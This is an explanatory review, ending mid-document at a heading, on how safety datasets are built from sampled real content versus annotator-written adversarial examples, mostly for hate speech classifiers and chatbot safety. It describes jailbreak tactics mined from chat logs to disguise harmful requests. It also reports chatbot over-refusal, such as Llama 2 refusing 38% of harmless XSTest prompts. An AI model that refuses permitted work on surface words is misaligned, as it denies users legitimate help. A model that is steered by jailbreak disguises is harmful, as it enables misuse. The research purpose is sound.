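# Adversarial Training Data for AI Safety: Examples Written by Annotators Versus Sampled Real Content

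## The two sources of data and what they are used for

A safety dataset is a collection of texts that developers use to train or test how an AI system handles harmful content. Each text usually has a label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Researchers can collect and label what people really post on social media or type to a chatbot, or they can have people write new texts, often to trick the system into making mistakes. Most of the controlled evidence on this choice comes from hate speech detection, where researchers have released public datasets since about 2016. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face the same choice whenever they need examples of dangerous requests.

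### What the data trains or tests

Much of this data goes into classifiers. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to give a text a label or a score. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) lists three uses for classifiers of online abuse: moderating posts that may break a platform's rules, measuring how much abuse there is and what drives it, and finding victims who need support. Many companies that run large platforms use classifiers to filter posts and send the suspect ones to human moderators for a final decision.

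Other classifiers screen exchanges between a chatbot and its users. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an open tool of the same name that checks whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the model's response is harmful, and whether the model refused. Refusal needs its own label because a harm label doesn't show whether the model answered. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (that is, how to stop a running program), a correct answer and an absurd refusal are both harmless. In one test, putting WildGuard in front of a chatbot cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts worded to get round a model's safety training, from 79.8% to 2.4%.

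Developers also use safety data for the chatbot's own model. They train it further on prompts paired with acceptable responses, and they test it by running a fixed set of prompts and counting how often it complies or refuses. Each item is therefore a prompt with some idea of what a good response would be, rather than the labeled text used for a classifier.

### Sampled, written and machine-written text

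Sampled content means posts, comments or chatbot prompts that real users produced for their own reasons and that researchers later collected and labelled. A written example is a text that a person composed for the dataset. That person is usually an annotator, someone the project pays to write or label text, but may also be one of the researchers. A third option, now that language models are good enough, is the machine-written example, which a model generates or paraphrases.

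One dataset can combine real, annotator-written and machine-written examples. WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, of which 1,888 (about 2%) are prompts from real conversations and 9,491 (11%) are prompts that annotators wrote for earlier projects. The remaining 87% is machine-written, but its trickier prompts use jailbreak tactics from real users. The team had GPT-4 identify these tactics in two public collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then disguised each plain request with two to seven of them chosen at random.

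Human writers also borrow from real content. For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), annotators wrote roughly 40,000 hateful and non-hateful texts over four rounds. In the last two rounds, they searched online for real hateful content as inspiration and had to change it substantially before entering it. The resulting examples are still written by annotators, but they are closer to sampled content than examples an annotator makes up.

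The labels that papers give their own data are not always reliable, so it is better to judge a dataset by who wrote the text and why. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test set) for everyday conversations that turn risky, builds new test cases around topics from what it calls authentic conversations between people and AI. The sources of those conversations include WildChat and HH-RLHF, a collection from the AI company Anthropic that Rao and colleagues count as annotator-written.

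The term "synthetic" causes the most confusion. In a 2021 conference paper, Vidgen and colleagues use it for examples that people invented, but today it nearly always means machine-generated. *NodeSyn* (2026), for example, contrasts "synthetic" queries from a language model with "human-authored" ones, so the 2021 dataset would count as human-authored under its terms. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, likewise uses "synthetic data" for pairs of risky and harmless texts generated by language models. A reader who applies the current meaning to the older papers will mistake evidence about human writers for evidence about machines.

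### The same subject, sampled and written

A sampled prompt about closing a frozen program might read, "script hung again, ctrl c does nothing, how do i close it without losing the csv". An annotator who wants a safety filter to raise a false alarm might write, "My Python process refuses to die. How do I kill it and make sure none of its children survive?" Both examples are invented, and both are harmless. In the second, "children" means other processes that the Python process has started.

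The sampled prompt has no capitals, assumes a situation that the reader has to guess at, and contains nothing that a filter would flag. A thousand prompts like it would teach a classifier very little about where harm begins. The written prompt is tidy and complete, and it packs three alarming words into two sentences because its author expects a classifier to react to words rather than meaning. It is adversarial if the classifier mislabels it but people can still label it easily. Hardly any real users would type it. An annotator can also do the reverse and write something hateful without a slur, hoping that the classifier will miss it.

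*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind, which share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to gut a fish or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, each with as few changes as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe questions when it ran with its original system prompt, and partly refused another 21.6%. This is strong evidence that the model overreacted to certain words. It doesn't show how often ordinary users ran into the problem, because the researchers chose the questions for their likeness to dangerous ones.

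### Counting mistakes

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless text and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. When a chatbot refuses a safe question, that is the counterpart of a false positive. Prevalence is the share of content in a setting that is harmful. If a classifier checks 1,000 posts and 50 are harmful, the prevalence is 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
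|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless | 20 (false positives) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful: 40 / 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier caught: 40 / 50, or 0.80. A developer can usually raise one at the expense of the other by making the classifier more or less cautious, so papers often report F1, which combines them:

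F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier can't earn a high score by flagging everything. Many hate speech papers report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The harmless class here scores 0.98, which brings macro F1 to 0.86. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is 97%, only two points higher than a classifier would score by never flagging anything.

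Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of posts that are harmful, which matters a great deal when comparing sampled and written data. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless ones has 97% precision on a test set that is half harmful. Where 0.7% of posts are harmful, which is one estimate for hate on Twitter, the same classifier's precision is about 21%, so roughly four in five flags are false alarms. In the dataset of Vidgen and colleagues, 54% of the entries are hateful. That balance helps training because the model sees many examples of both classes, but precision measured on such a set doesn't predict precision on a real platform.

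Hate speech classifiers raise false alarms over words like "gay", which appear in toxic posts so often that models learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate, and over slurs that have been reclaimed by the people they targeted. They miss hate when the writer misspells words or replaces letters with digits, and when it targets a group that the training data left out. Vidgen and colleagues cite earlier research for all of these problems. Several are gaps in the dataset as much as faults in the model, which is the main reason for adding written examples to sampled ones.

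For chatbots, how much a refusal matters also depends on how common that type of harmful prompt is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of harmful test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of such prompts in real chats. The paper tries this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with prevalence figures from WildChat. The model refused 95% of the hateful or toxic test prompts and 85% of the sexual ones. Hateful or toxic prompts make up 0.14% of real chats and sexual ones 5.9%, so the formula gives about 7 unrefused hateful or toxic prompts per 100,000 and about 900 unrefused sexual ones. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The estimate is rough because it assumes that the model treats real prompts as it treats test prompts. It requires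 both sources of data, with a constructed test supplying the refusal rate and sampled chats supplying the prevalence.

### Where existing datasets come from

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 public text datasets for language model safety, released between June 2018 and December 2024. People, usually the researchers who published the dataset, wrote 70 of them by hand. Another 26 came from templates. HolisticBias, for instance, combines 26 sentence patterns with around 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases with little grammatical variety. Language models generated all the text in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets consist of natural conversations between users and chatbots.

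The paper presents this as a weakness. It questions whether templates and generated text can reproduce the messiness of real use, and points out that the growing interest in jailbreaks is relevant to skilled attackers but reveals little about vulnerable people who mean no harm.

Three features of the review limit what can be concluded from its numbers. First, the datasets it counts overlap. Of the 59 released in 2024, 34 took some or all of their text from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before, so a modest number of original prompts keeps reappearing in new datasets. Second, 112 of the 144 datasets are used only for testing, so the review provides less evidence about what people train on. Third, it covers only public data, and 11 of the 16 leading model releases that came with safety results relied on undisclosed datasets. A company with millions of users could be training on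 their conversations without the review counting them.

Later reviews are larger or more recent, but they count other things. Yu and colleagues looked at 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% use a fixed set of data and 68% test a single exchange at a time. They recommend drawing more test material from real conversations but do not count how many benchmarks already do. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) describes 43 papers up to June 2025, in which researchers translated existing benchmarks, wrote new prompts, collected posts from the web or had models generate text. Only 30% of the datasets it reviews are clearly documented as containing adversarial examples. The closest to an updated breakdown is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which examines 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects. Benchmark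 developers wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of them, reused older benchmarks for 42.6% and generated items with language models for 31.2%. The shares overlap because most benchmarks mix their sources. The sample ends in 2024, so it misses the growth in machine-written data since then.

Hate speech research, by contrast, mostly uses real content. Of the 63 abuse datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 27 came from Twitter. Twitter is again the most common source among the 28 English datasets in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), with 12, and few of the 28 have no real-world content. Access probably explains much of the difference, since tweets were public, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private and held by the company that runs it.

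Sampled chat data can look very different from what a researcher would write. *AICompanionBench* (2026) contains 2,123 interactions between people and AI companions. About 48% of them fall under sexual behaviour, a larger share than someone planning a balanced test set would choose. The paper attributes this share to what people actually use these platforms for.

### What a dataset builder has to decide

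People who build these datasets, or decide whether to trust them, face much the same decisions in much the same order. The first is how to sample real content, because harmful posts are rare and every shortcut for finding them, such as searching for slurs, skews the sample. If sampling leaves gaps, annotators can write examples to fill them, and the builder must decide whether they should write against a live model that shows them immediately whether they have fooled it. A small team soon starts to repeat itself, so the builder must also decide how to get varied examples, how many people to hire, who they should be, and how much each may contribute. The work costs money and needs expert supervision, and people who spend months reading and writing abuse need care. After collecting the texts, the builder has to check whether they resemble what people really post. The final question is whether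 a model performs better on the content it will process in use when it is trained on annotator-written examples, sampled ones, machine-written ones, or a mixture.

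## Sampling real content: methods and the biases they bring

### Random sampling

The simplest way to sample real posts is to draw them at random from a whole platform. Each post has the same chance of selection, so the share of harmful posts in the sample is a fair estimate of their prevalence, and the harmless posts are as varied as those on the platform. However, the sample will contain very few harmful posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) describes how an earlier team labelled 37,000 random Wikipedia comments and found personal attacks in only 0.9% of them, or about 330. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) quotes an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 1%, a dataset builder who wants 1,000 abusive posts must label about 100,000, and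 even that sample might include only one or two attacks on a small minority.

Most researchers therefore narrow the search. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets. Keyword search was the most common method (73 datasets), followed by choosing particular pages or communities (26) and particular users (25). Only seven used scores from an existing model, and 47 combined several methods. Even a random sample may come from a narrow source. One team sampled at random from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, so its sample represents only that forum. HateDay, a random sample of one day's tweets, is a rare exception.

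### Keyword search

In a keyword search, researchers choose a list of words, retrieve posts that contain any of them, and label as many as their budget allows. Waseem and Hovy, who built one of the field's most used datasets in 2016, searched Twitter for 17 terms, found about 130,000 tweets and labelled 16,914. About 31% were hateful, at least ten times the rate in a random sample. Another popular dataset used HateBase, a crowd-sourced dictionary of hate words, but only 5.8% of its tweets were hateful, presumably because people use many of those words harmlessly.

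Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, compared keyword and random sampling. They labelled 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria for whether they mention gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. For each country they took 1,500 comments by keyword, 1,500 at random and 200 that matched no keyword. In the keyword samples, 66% of comments were about gender, compared with 24% to 35% in the random samples.

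The keywords also skewed the sample toward negative comments. Among randomly sampled comments about gender on which the annotators agreed, 18% were negative, compared with 46% in the full dataset, which includes the keyword samples. A classifier trained on the full dataset would learn that comments about gender are negative nearly half the time. The keyword list was also less thorough than it looked. A language model suggested terms and local experts reviewed them, but only 776 of the 1,530 final entries appeared in the comments the team had collected.

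The words in a keyword list affect which content the search misses. A list of slurs finds open abuse but misses hostility expressed without them. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes this problem in MMHS150K, a Twitter dataset of posts with images. Almost every post contains a hate word and implicit hate is extremely scarce, so the researchers had language models write the missing cases. A list of contentious topics is better at finding stereotypes and sarcasm because it can match posts that contain no slurs. But a classifier trained on those posts may learn to treat the topic itself as abuse.

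### Topic bias in a popular dataset

Wiegand and colleagues showed how badly that can go wrong by running the same simple text classifier on six public datasets, after reducing all the labels to "abusive" and "not abusive". They also measured what share of each dataset's abusive posts contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words, and called these posts explicit abuse. The table lists the datasets by first author, except for Kaggle, which is named after the website that hosted a competition on it. "Boosted random" means that the dataset's creators started from a random sample and added posts likely to be abusive. "Topic-based" means that they started from search terms or subjects they chose.

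| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts | Explicit share of abuse | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 0.88 |
| Founta | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 0.87 |
| Razavi | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 0.83 |
| Warner | Topic-based | 14.3% | 51.3% | 0.72 |
| Waseem | Topic-based | 35.3% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| Kumar | Topic-based | 58.1% | 32.7% | 0.70 |

Implicit abuse is harder to detect, so the classifier scored lower on datasets where less of the abuse was explicit. The exception was the Waseem dataset, where it scored 0.80 although more than half the abuse was implicit. Because so many researchers used this dataset, its high scores made it look as if classifiers could already handle implicit abuse.

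Many of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected were about whether women should commentate on football matches, and many of those were sexist. When Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in the Waseem dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", whereas their list for the Founta dataset consisted of swear words and slurs.

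The researchers then collected 500 new tweets at random that mentioned football or sport, and ran a classifier trained on the Waseem data on them. It flagged 70% as abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were, so more than nine in ten flags were false alarms. In another test, they deleted 25 topic words unrelated to abuse and retrained the classifier, and macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. These drops are large for a change to about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and they understate the problem because the team picked its 25 words from only the 100 most strongly associated with abuse.

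The other topic-based datasets have similar faults. In Warner's dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. In Kumar's, drawn from Facebook pages on contentious subjects, ordinary Arabic names are strongly associated with abuse, so a filter trained on that data could penalise people for their names.

Researchers can't see this bias when they train and test on the same dataset, because the test posts share it. Wiegand and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a different dataset. Classifiers trained on the Waseem data scored only 0.53 to 0.62 on the other five datasets, whereas those trained on Kaggle and Founta scored about 0.85 on each other's data. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of abuse, which merging the labels does not remove. The football test is more convincing evidence because it avoids that problem.

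Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, raised a fair objection to the six-way comparison. The datasets come from different websites, so a low score might reflect the website rather than the sampling method. To test this, they applied random and topic-based sampling to the same data. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with random sampling and 0.52 with topic-based sampling. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from another platform, the scores were 0.34 and 0.29. Topic-based samples were harder to classify both times, but the website made a bigger difference than the method. Topic-based sampling also did not reliably increase the share of abusive comments, which rose from 8.1% to 9.3% on Civil Comments but fell from 9.5% to 6.2% on Wikipedia. These results weaken the table's general ranking of methods, but they don't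 affect the football result, which concerns a single dataset.

A dataset builder can easily check for topic bias by listing the words most associated with each label and looking for any that are unrelated to it. If there are only a few, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random posts that contain them. For example, most random tweets about football aren't sexist, so adding them weakens the false association between football and sexism.

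### Choosing communities or users

Researchers can also choose places where they expect abuse and collect whatever is posted there. Of the posts from Facebook pages in the Kumar dataset, 58% were abusive, the highest share of the six datasets. The Wikipedia team that found so few attacks by random sampling added 78,000 comments by users moderators had blocked. This approach can find misspelled slurs, coded insults and abuse with no telltale words, but it misses abuse by people nobody has reported and hostility in places not known for it.

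Its other weakness is that a few people may supply most of the examples. This happened by accident in the Waseem dataset, where one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets (1,915 of them) and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Rahman and colleagues cite a different analysis, in which the most prolific author wrote 96% of the racist tweets and 44% of the sexist ones. By either count, a classifier can score well on racism just by recognising how one person writes. Two research teams gave their classifiers information about each tweet's author and reported good results, but they tested only on this dataset. The remedy is to limit the number of posts per author.

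### Searching without a list of hate words

Rahman and colleagues wanted to find more hate speech than a random sample contains without relying on a word list, so they borrowed a technique called pooling from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to a query, but a large collection has too many to read. They therefore run many different search systems and have people judge only the documents that at least one system ranks highly.

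The hate speech version works like this:

1. The team collected a random sample of tweets from May and June 2017 and kept about 13.6 million in English.
2. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older hate speech datasets, which gave 25 models.
3. Any tweet that at least one model scored above a set threshold went into the pool.
4. They drew tweets at random from the pool, and three crowd workers labelled each one.

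The random draw matters because the top-scoring tweets were too similar. A lower threshold brings in more varied tweets, but a smaller share of them are hateful.

In the final dataset of about 5,000 tweets the prevalence of hate is 14.12%. To measure what a word list would have missed, the paper defines relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (N_T − N_TH) / N_TH

N_T is the number of hateful posts in the dataset, and N_TH is the number of those that contain a known hate word. The pooled dataset has a relative coverage of 14.60%. The earlier Founta dataset, which mixes random and keyword sampling, has a relative coverage of 10.40% and a prevalence of 4.96%. The paper describes relative coverage as a percentage of the hateful posts, but the formula divides by N_TH. A relative coverage of 14.60% therefore means that there are about 15 hateful tweets without a known hate word for every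 100 with one, so 12.7% of all hateful tweets contain no such word. For Founta, the share is 9.4%.

So pooling found hate at nearly three times the rate, and slightly more of it contained no hate words. The gain in efficiency is useful, but the advantage in coverage is small and is based on fewer than 100 tweets. By the same calculation, Founta's dataset of about 92,000 tweets contains around 430 hateful ones without a listed word. Some of the difference may also come from how broadly the paper defines hate. Of its two examples of hateful tweets without hate words, one mocks Republicans and the other mocks liberals, and many definitions of hate speech don't cover political parties.

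The paper also gives four keyword-based datasets a relative coverage of 0%, on the grounds that a search for hate words can only return posts that contain them. That figure is almost certainly wrong for the Waseem dataset, because its search terms included topics as well as slurs. Wiegand and colleagues, using a different lexicon, found an abusive word in fewer than half of the dataset's abusive posts.

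A deeper limitation, which Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, is that pooling depends on older datasets. All five were built at least partly through targeted searches, and the models trained on them seem to reproduce this bias. About two thirds of the tweets in the paper's test set contain a listed hate word, although nobody searched for those words. Pooling is also likely to miss hate that the older datasets missed.

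Classifiers also do worst on the tweets without hate words. The best of the team's three, based on the language model BERT, had an F1 score for hateful tweets of 0.48 when a hate word was present and 0.27 when it wasn't. The direction of the difference is believable, but the test set had only 15 hateful tweets without a hate word, and BERT identified four of them.

Active learning avoids the need for older datasets. A model starts from a few labelled posts, picks the next one for a person to label, retrains on the answer, and repeats. Starting from ten tweets, Rahman and colleagues found about 80% of the hateful tweets after labelling half the collection. Picking the tweet with the highest predicted chance of being hateful worked better than picking the one with the least certain prediction. They tested this only on tweets that pooling had already selected, so it is unclear how well the method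 would work on a raw stream, where hate is far rarer.

*ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, uses a classifier to select tweets but has a sensible way to find hate that the classifier misses. For each year from 2013 to 2022, it includes 500 tweets selected by score, with 50 from each tenth of the scale. Annotators therefore also read tweets that the classifier scored as harmless.

### Logs of conversations with chatbots

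For language models, the equivalent of sampled posts is a log of what people typed to a chatbot. Outside researchers depend on a few public collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains chats from the researchers' own free website, where visitors could chat with one model or compare two. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels prompts from a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses screenshots, posted by users on a fan forum, of conversations with Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a college student.

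| Dataset | Contents | How users agreed | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1.04 million conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | Two consent screens before the chat opens | 10.5% of user messages flagged by at least one of two tools |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations with 25 models, April to August 2023 | Terms of use on the website | 5.4% of conversations flagged |
| ToxicChat | 10,166 opening prompts, March and April 2023 | Notice on the demo's website | 7.1% toxic, of which researchers confirmed the likely cases |
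| RICoTA | 609 dialogues | Users posted them publicly themselves | No comparable figure |

The shares of content reported as harmful are hard to compare across datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M counts a conversation as harmful if a tool flags any message in it, including the model's, while WildChat's figures are for individual user messages. The tools are also unreliable. WildChat's two tools flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both, and a manual check found that most messages flagged by only one tool were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool at the time caught only 12% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat.

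Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the WildChat user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. The tool flagged only 0.05% of all user messages for self-harm, so a team that wanted 1,000 such messages would have to search about two million. Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M has a figure for requests for help with weapons or hacking, because the tool had no category for them. The logs are therefore a poor source of dangerous requests. They are better for learning how people phrase things, and the WildTeaming project mined them for jailbreak tactics.

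Social media posts are a poor substitute for chatbot logs. Lin and colleagues trained the same model on six older toxicity datasets and on their own dataset, ToxicChat, then tested each version on ToxicChat. The best of the six older datasets gave an F1 of 0.52, and all six combined gave 0.43, compared with 0.72 for ToxicChat's own training data. The model trained on a well-known set of Wikipedia comments recognised fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts. Harmful text takes a different form on chatbots because people ask questions and give instructions there, rather than posting opinions as they do on social media.

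### Whose conversations are in the logs

The people in these logs are not typical chatbot users. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and links to it spread on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues think most of its users work in or around IT. They also suspect the service attracted people who wanted to type things they would avoid on a site that requires an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat compared with a random sample of chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset available.

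Visitors to the LMSYS website were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that their conversations are shorter than WildChat's and include more edge cases and badly defined tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that adversarial and explicit prompts are overrepresented in these sessions. However, when Zhao and colleagues ran the same tool for detecting harmful content on both datasets, it flagged 6.1% of user messages in WildChat and 3.1% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's free, anonymous access to ChatGPT seems to have attracted more harmful prompts than LMSYS's invitation to test models.

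The rate also varies by model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 3% of conversations with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna included a flagged user message, compared with 23% for the 33-billion version. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the gap, but a few users may have found that the 33-billion version would write what they wanted and used it repeatedly.

Author bias is as much a problem in chatbot logs as on Twitter. The most common jailbreak prompt in WildChat, an instruction to write sexual stories, occurs 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 IP addresses and their 677,000 conversations when cleaning a later, larger release of WildChat. Dataset builders should remove duplicates and limit the number of prompts per user, although IP addresses identify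 users only roughly.

People may also behave differently when they know that researchers will read what they type. Someone planning a crime has a reason to go elsewhere, and so does someone in distress who doesn't want to be identified. Others may show off. The users in RICoTA picked which conversations to share with other fans, and about half of the dialogues show them testing the chatbot, for instance by trying to extract personal information or to train it into a sexual role. Researchers can't measure this effect from the logs alone, because the logs contain no conversations from people who refused to take part.

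A company's own logs have gaps too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. Its main sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts and Temporary Chats, a mode that someone with a sensitive request might well choose.

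Even so, the sample was very good for measuring how often a model misbehaves. The team took real conversations, had a new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. When the rate of some type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. Predictions from WildChat were weaker but still informative.

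### Deleted posts, missing context and access to data

Sampled content also disappears over time. Researchers who build datasets from social media often publish only post IDs, so anyone using the data has to download the text again. Some of the Waseem tweets had disappeared within a few years. The losses are probably not random, since platforms tend to remove the worst posts. Even a fresh sample lacks whatever moderators have already taken down. Chat logs can have a similar gap. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the largest public release of WildChat contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. It is therefore a good source of harmless prompts but not of harmful ones.

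Publishing the full text avoids decay but creates privacy problems. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from WildChat and replaced IP addresses with codes, but they accept that someone could still link one user's conversations. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves rather than show private details to crowd workers. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* explains that publishing comments from news sites may require the host's approval and sometimes a change to its privacy policy.

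Annotators often see a post without the conversation around it. Koch and colleagues showed their annotators only the text of each comment. In Nigeria, no two annotators agreed on the attitude of 306 of the 1,623 comments about gender (19%). Many of these were short phrases such as "big boy" or "man must hustle", which can be praise, teasing or a stereotype. Missing context is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because annotators in India worked under the same conditions and the figure there was only 1%.

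Sampled content also goes out of date as slang changes and new targets of abuse appear. A classifier trained on tweets from 2017 has had no training on insults coined since then. *ParsHate* deals with this by sampling every year separately. Chat logs go out of date even faster because the models change too. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, so a jailbreak that worked in the early logs may be useless for testing a newer system. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, and concluded that recent conversations might have been a better basis for their predictions.

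New data has become harder to get. Twitter (now X), the main source of hate speech datasets, ended free research access in 2023. Its terms forbid scraping without permission, and they also forbid using posts to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Reddit began charging for heavy use of its data in the same year. It runs a programme for academic researchers, but its terms require permission to train models on users' posts. YouTube is more open. Koch and colleagues collected 1.7 billion comments through its official interface between May 2025 and February 2026.

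Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data, under rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests. A university team that wants to measure hate on a platform could qualify, but a company that wants training data for its own filter could not. Confidentiality rules may also prevent researchers from publishing any non-public posts they obtain. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

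## Having annotators write examples against a live model

Sampling yields few examples of some kinds of text, such as hate without slurs and harmless posts that sound hateful. A team can write these texts itself, but it has to guess which ones a classifier will mislabel. Letting the writers test each new text on a working classifier removes much of the guesswork, because they see at once whether the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call this method dynamic adversarial data collection when the team repeats it over several rounds and retrains the classifier after each one.

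Two hate speech studies from 2020 and 2021 describe in detail how annotators write examples against a live model. The models they used are tiny by current standards, so their scores are outdated, but the procedure is still in use.

### The procedure

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe the web platform that both studies used. A round works like this:

1. The team trains a classifier on whatever labelled data it already has. This is the target model.
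2. An annotator types a text into a web page and chooses the correct label, for example "not hateful".
3. The target model classifies the text immediately, and the page shows its verdict and how confident it was. If the verdict differs from the annotator's label, the text has fooled the model.
4. Other annotators check the label.
5. Experts settle disputes by correcting the label, editing the text or discarding it.
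6. The team sets some of the new data aside for testing and retrains the model on the rest, together with the older data.
7. The retrained model becomes the next target, and the annotators start again.

Suppose an annotator enters "this cup is totally rubbish", labels it harmless, and the model flags it as hateful. The annotator has found a false positive and can try other objects and insults to see how far the weakness extends. If the model instead classifies the sentence correctly but with low confidence, a small change of wording may be enough to cause an error. The platform can also highlight the words that most affected the model's prediction.

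Without checks by other people, an annotator could appear to fool the model by choosing the wrong label or writing something nobody can interpret. Training on these examples would make the model worse.

### Four rounds of writing

Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021 with 20 trained annotators. All their classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters. They trained the first on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets, of which 22% were hateful or toxic. The annotators then produced 41,255 new entries, 54% of them hateful. In the table, the model error rate is the share of entries the target model misclassified, and "subtle hate" is implicit abuse of a group, which the paper calls "animosity".

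| Round | Where annotators got their ideas | Entries | Model error rate | Subtle hate, as a share of hateful entries | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own invention | 11,157 | 54.7% | Not recorded | Not reported |
| 2 | Assigned types of tricky text | 9,996 | 34.3% | 15% | 0.815 |
| 3 | Real hateful posts, always altered | 9,950 | 27.8% | 24% | 0.55 |
| 4 | Real posts about one assigned group | 10,152 | 27.7% | 29% | 0.52 |

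In round 1, the annotators had no advice on the model's weaknesses and relied on their imagination and the model's live classifications. One other annotator checked each entry. Experts received 1,011 of the entries and discarded 385 that could not be fixed. Inventing entries freely also led to repetition. According to *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (2021), the notes published with the data, every duplicate entry came from round 1, and a later release removes them.

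In round 2 the team assigned annotators 22 "pivots", types of text chosen from earlier research on what confuses classifiers. Ten were mostly ways of disguising hate, such as rhetorical questions, deliberate misspellings and attacks phrased in positive words. The other twelve were harmless, and included swearing for emphasis, quoting hate in order to condemn it, and complaints about objects, animals or institutions. In "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood", for example, "black" describes an animal, though it can also refer to people.

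Some annotators wrote unrealistic texts to fit their pivots, so in round 3 the team had annotators base their entries on real hateful posts. A parallel Dynabench project on product and service reviews offers some independent support for starting from real text. In that project, Kiela and colleagues found that workers who edited a real sentence produced more varied language than workers who wrote from scratch.

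Round 4 kept the real posts and gave each annotator one target group, such as women or Muslims. The annotators read forums hostile to that group to find more nuanced forms of abuse against it. They also looked for harmless text that was hard to classify, such as neutral discussions of the same group.

### Contrast pairs

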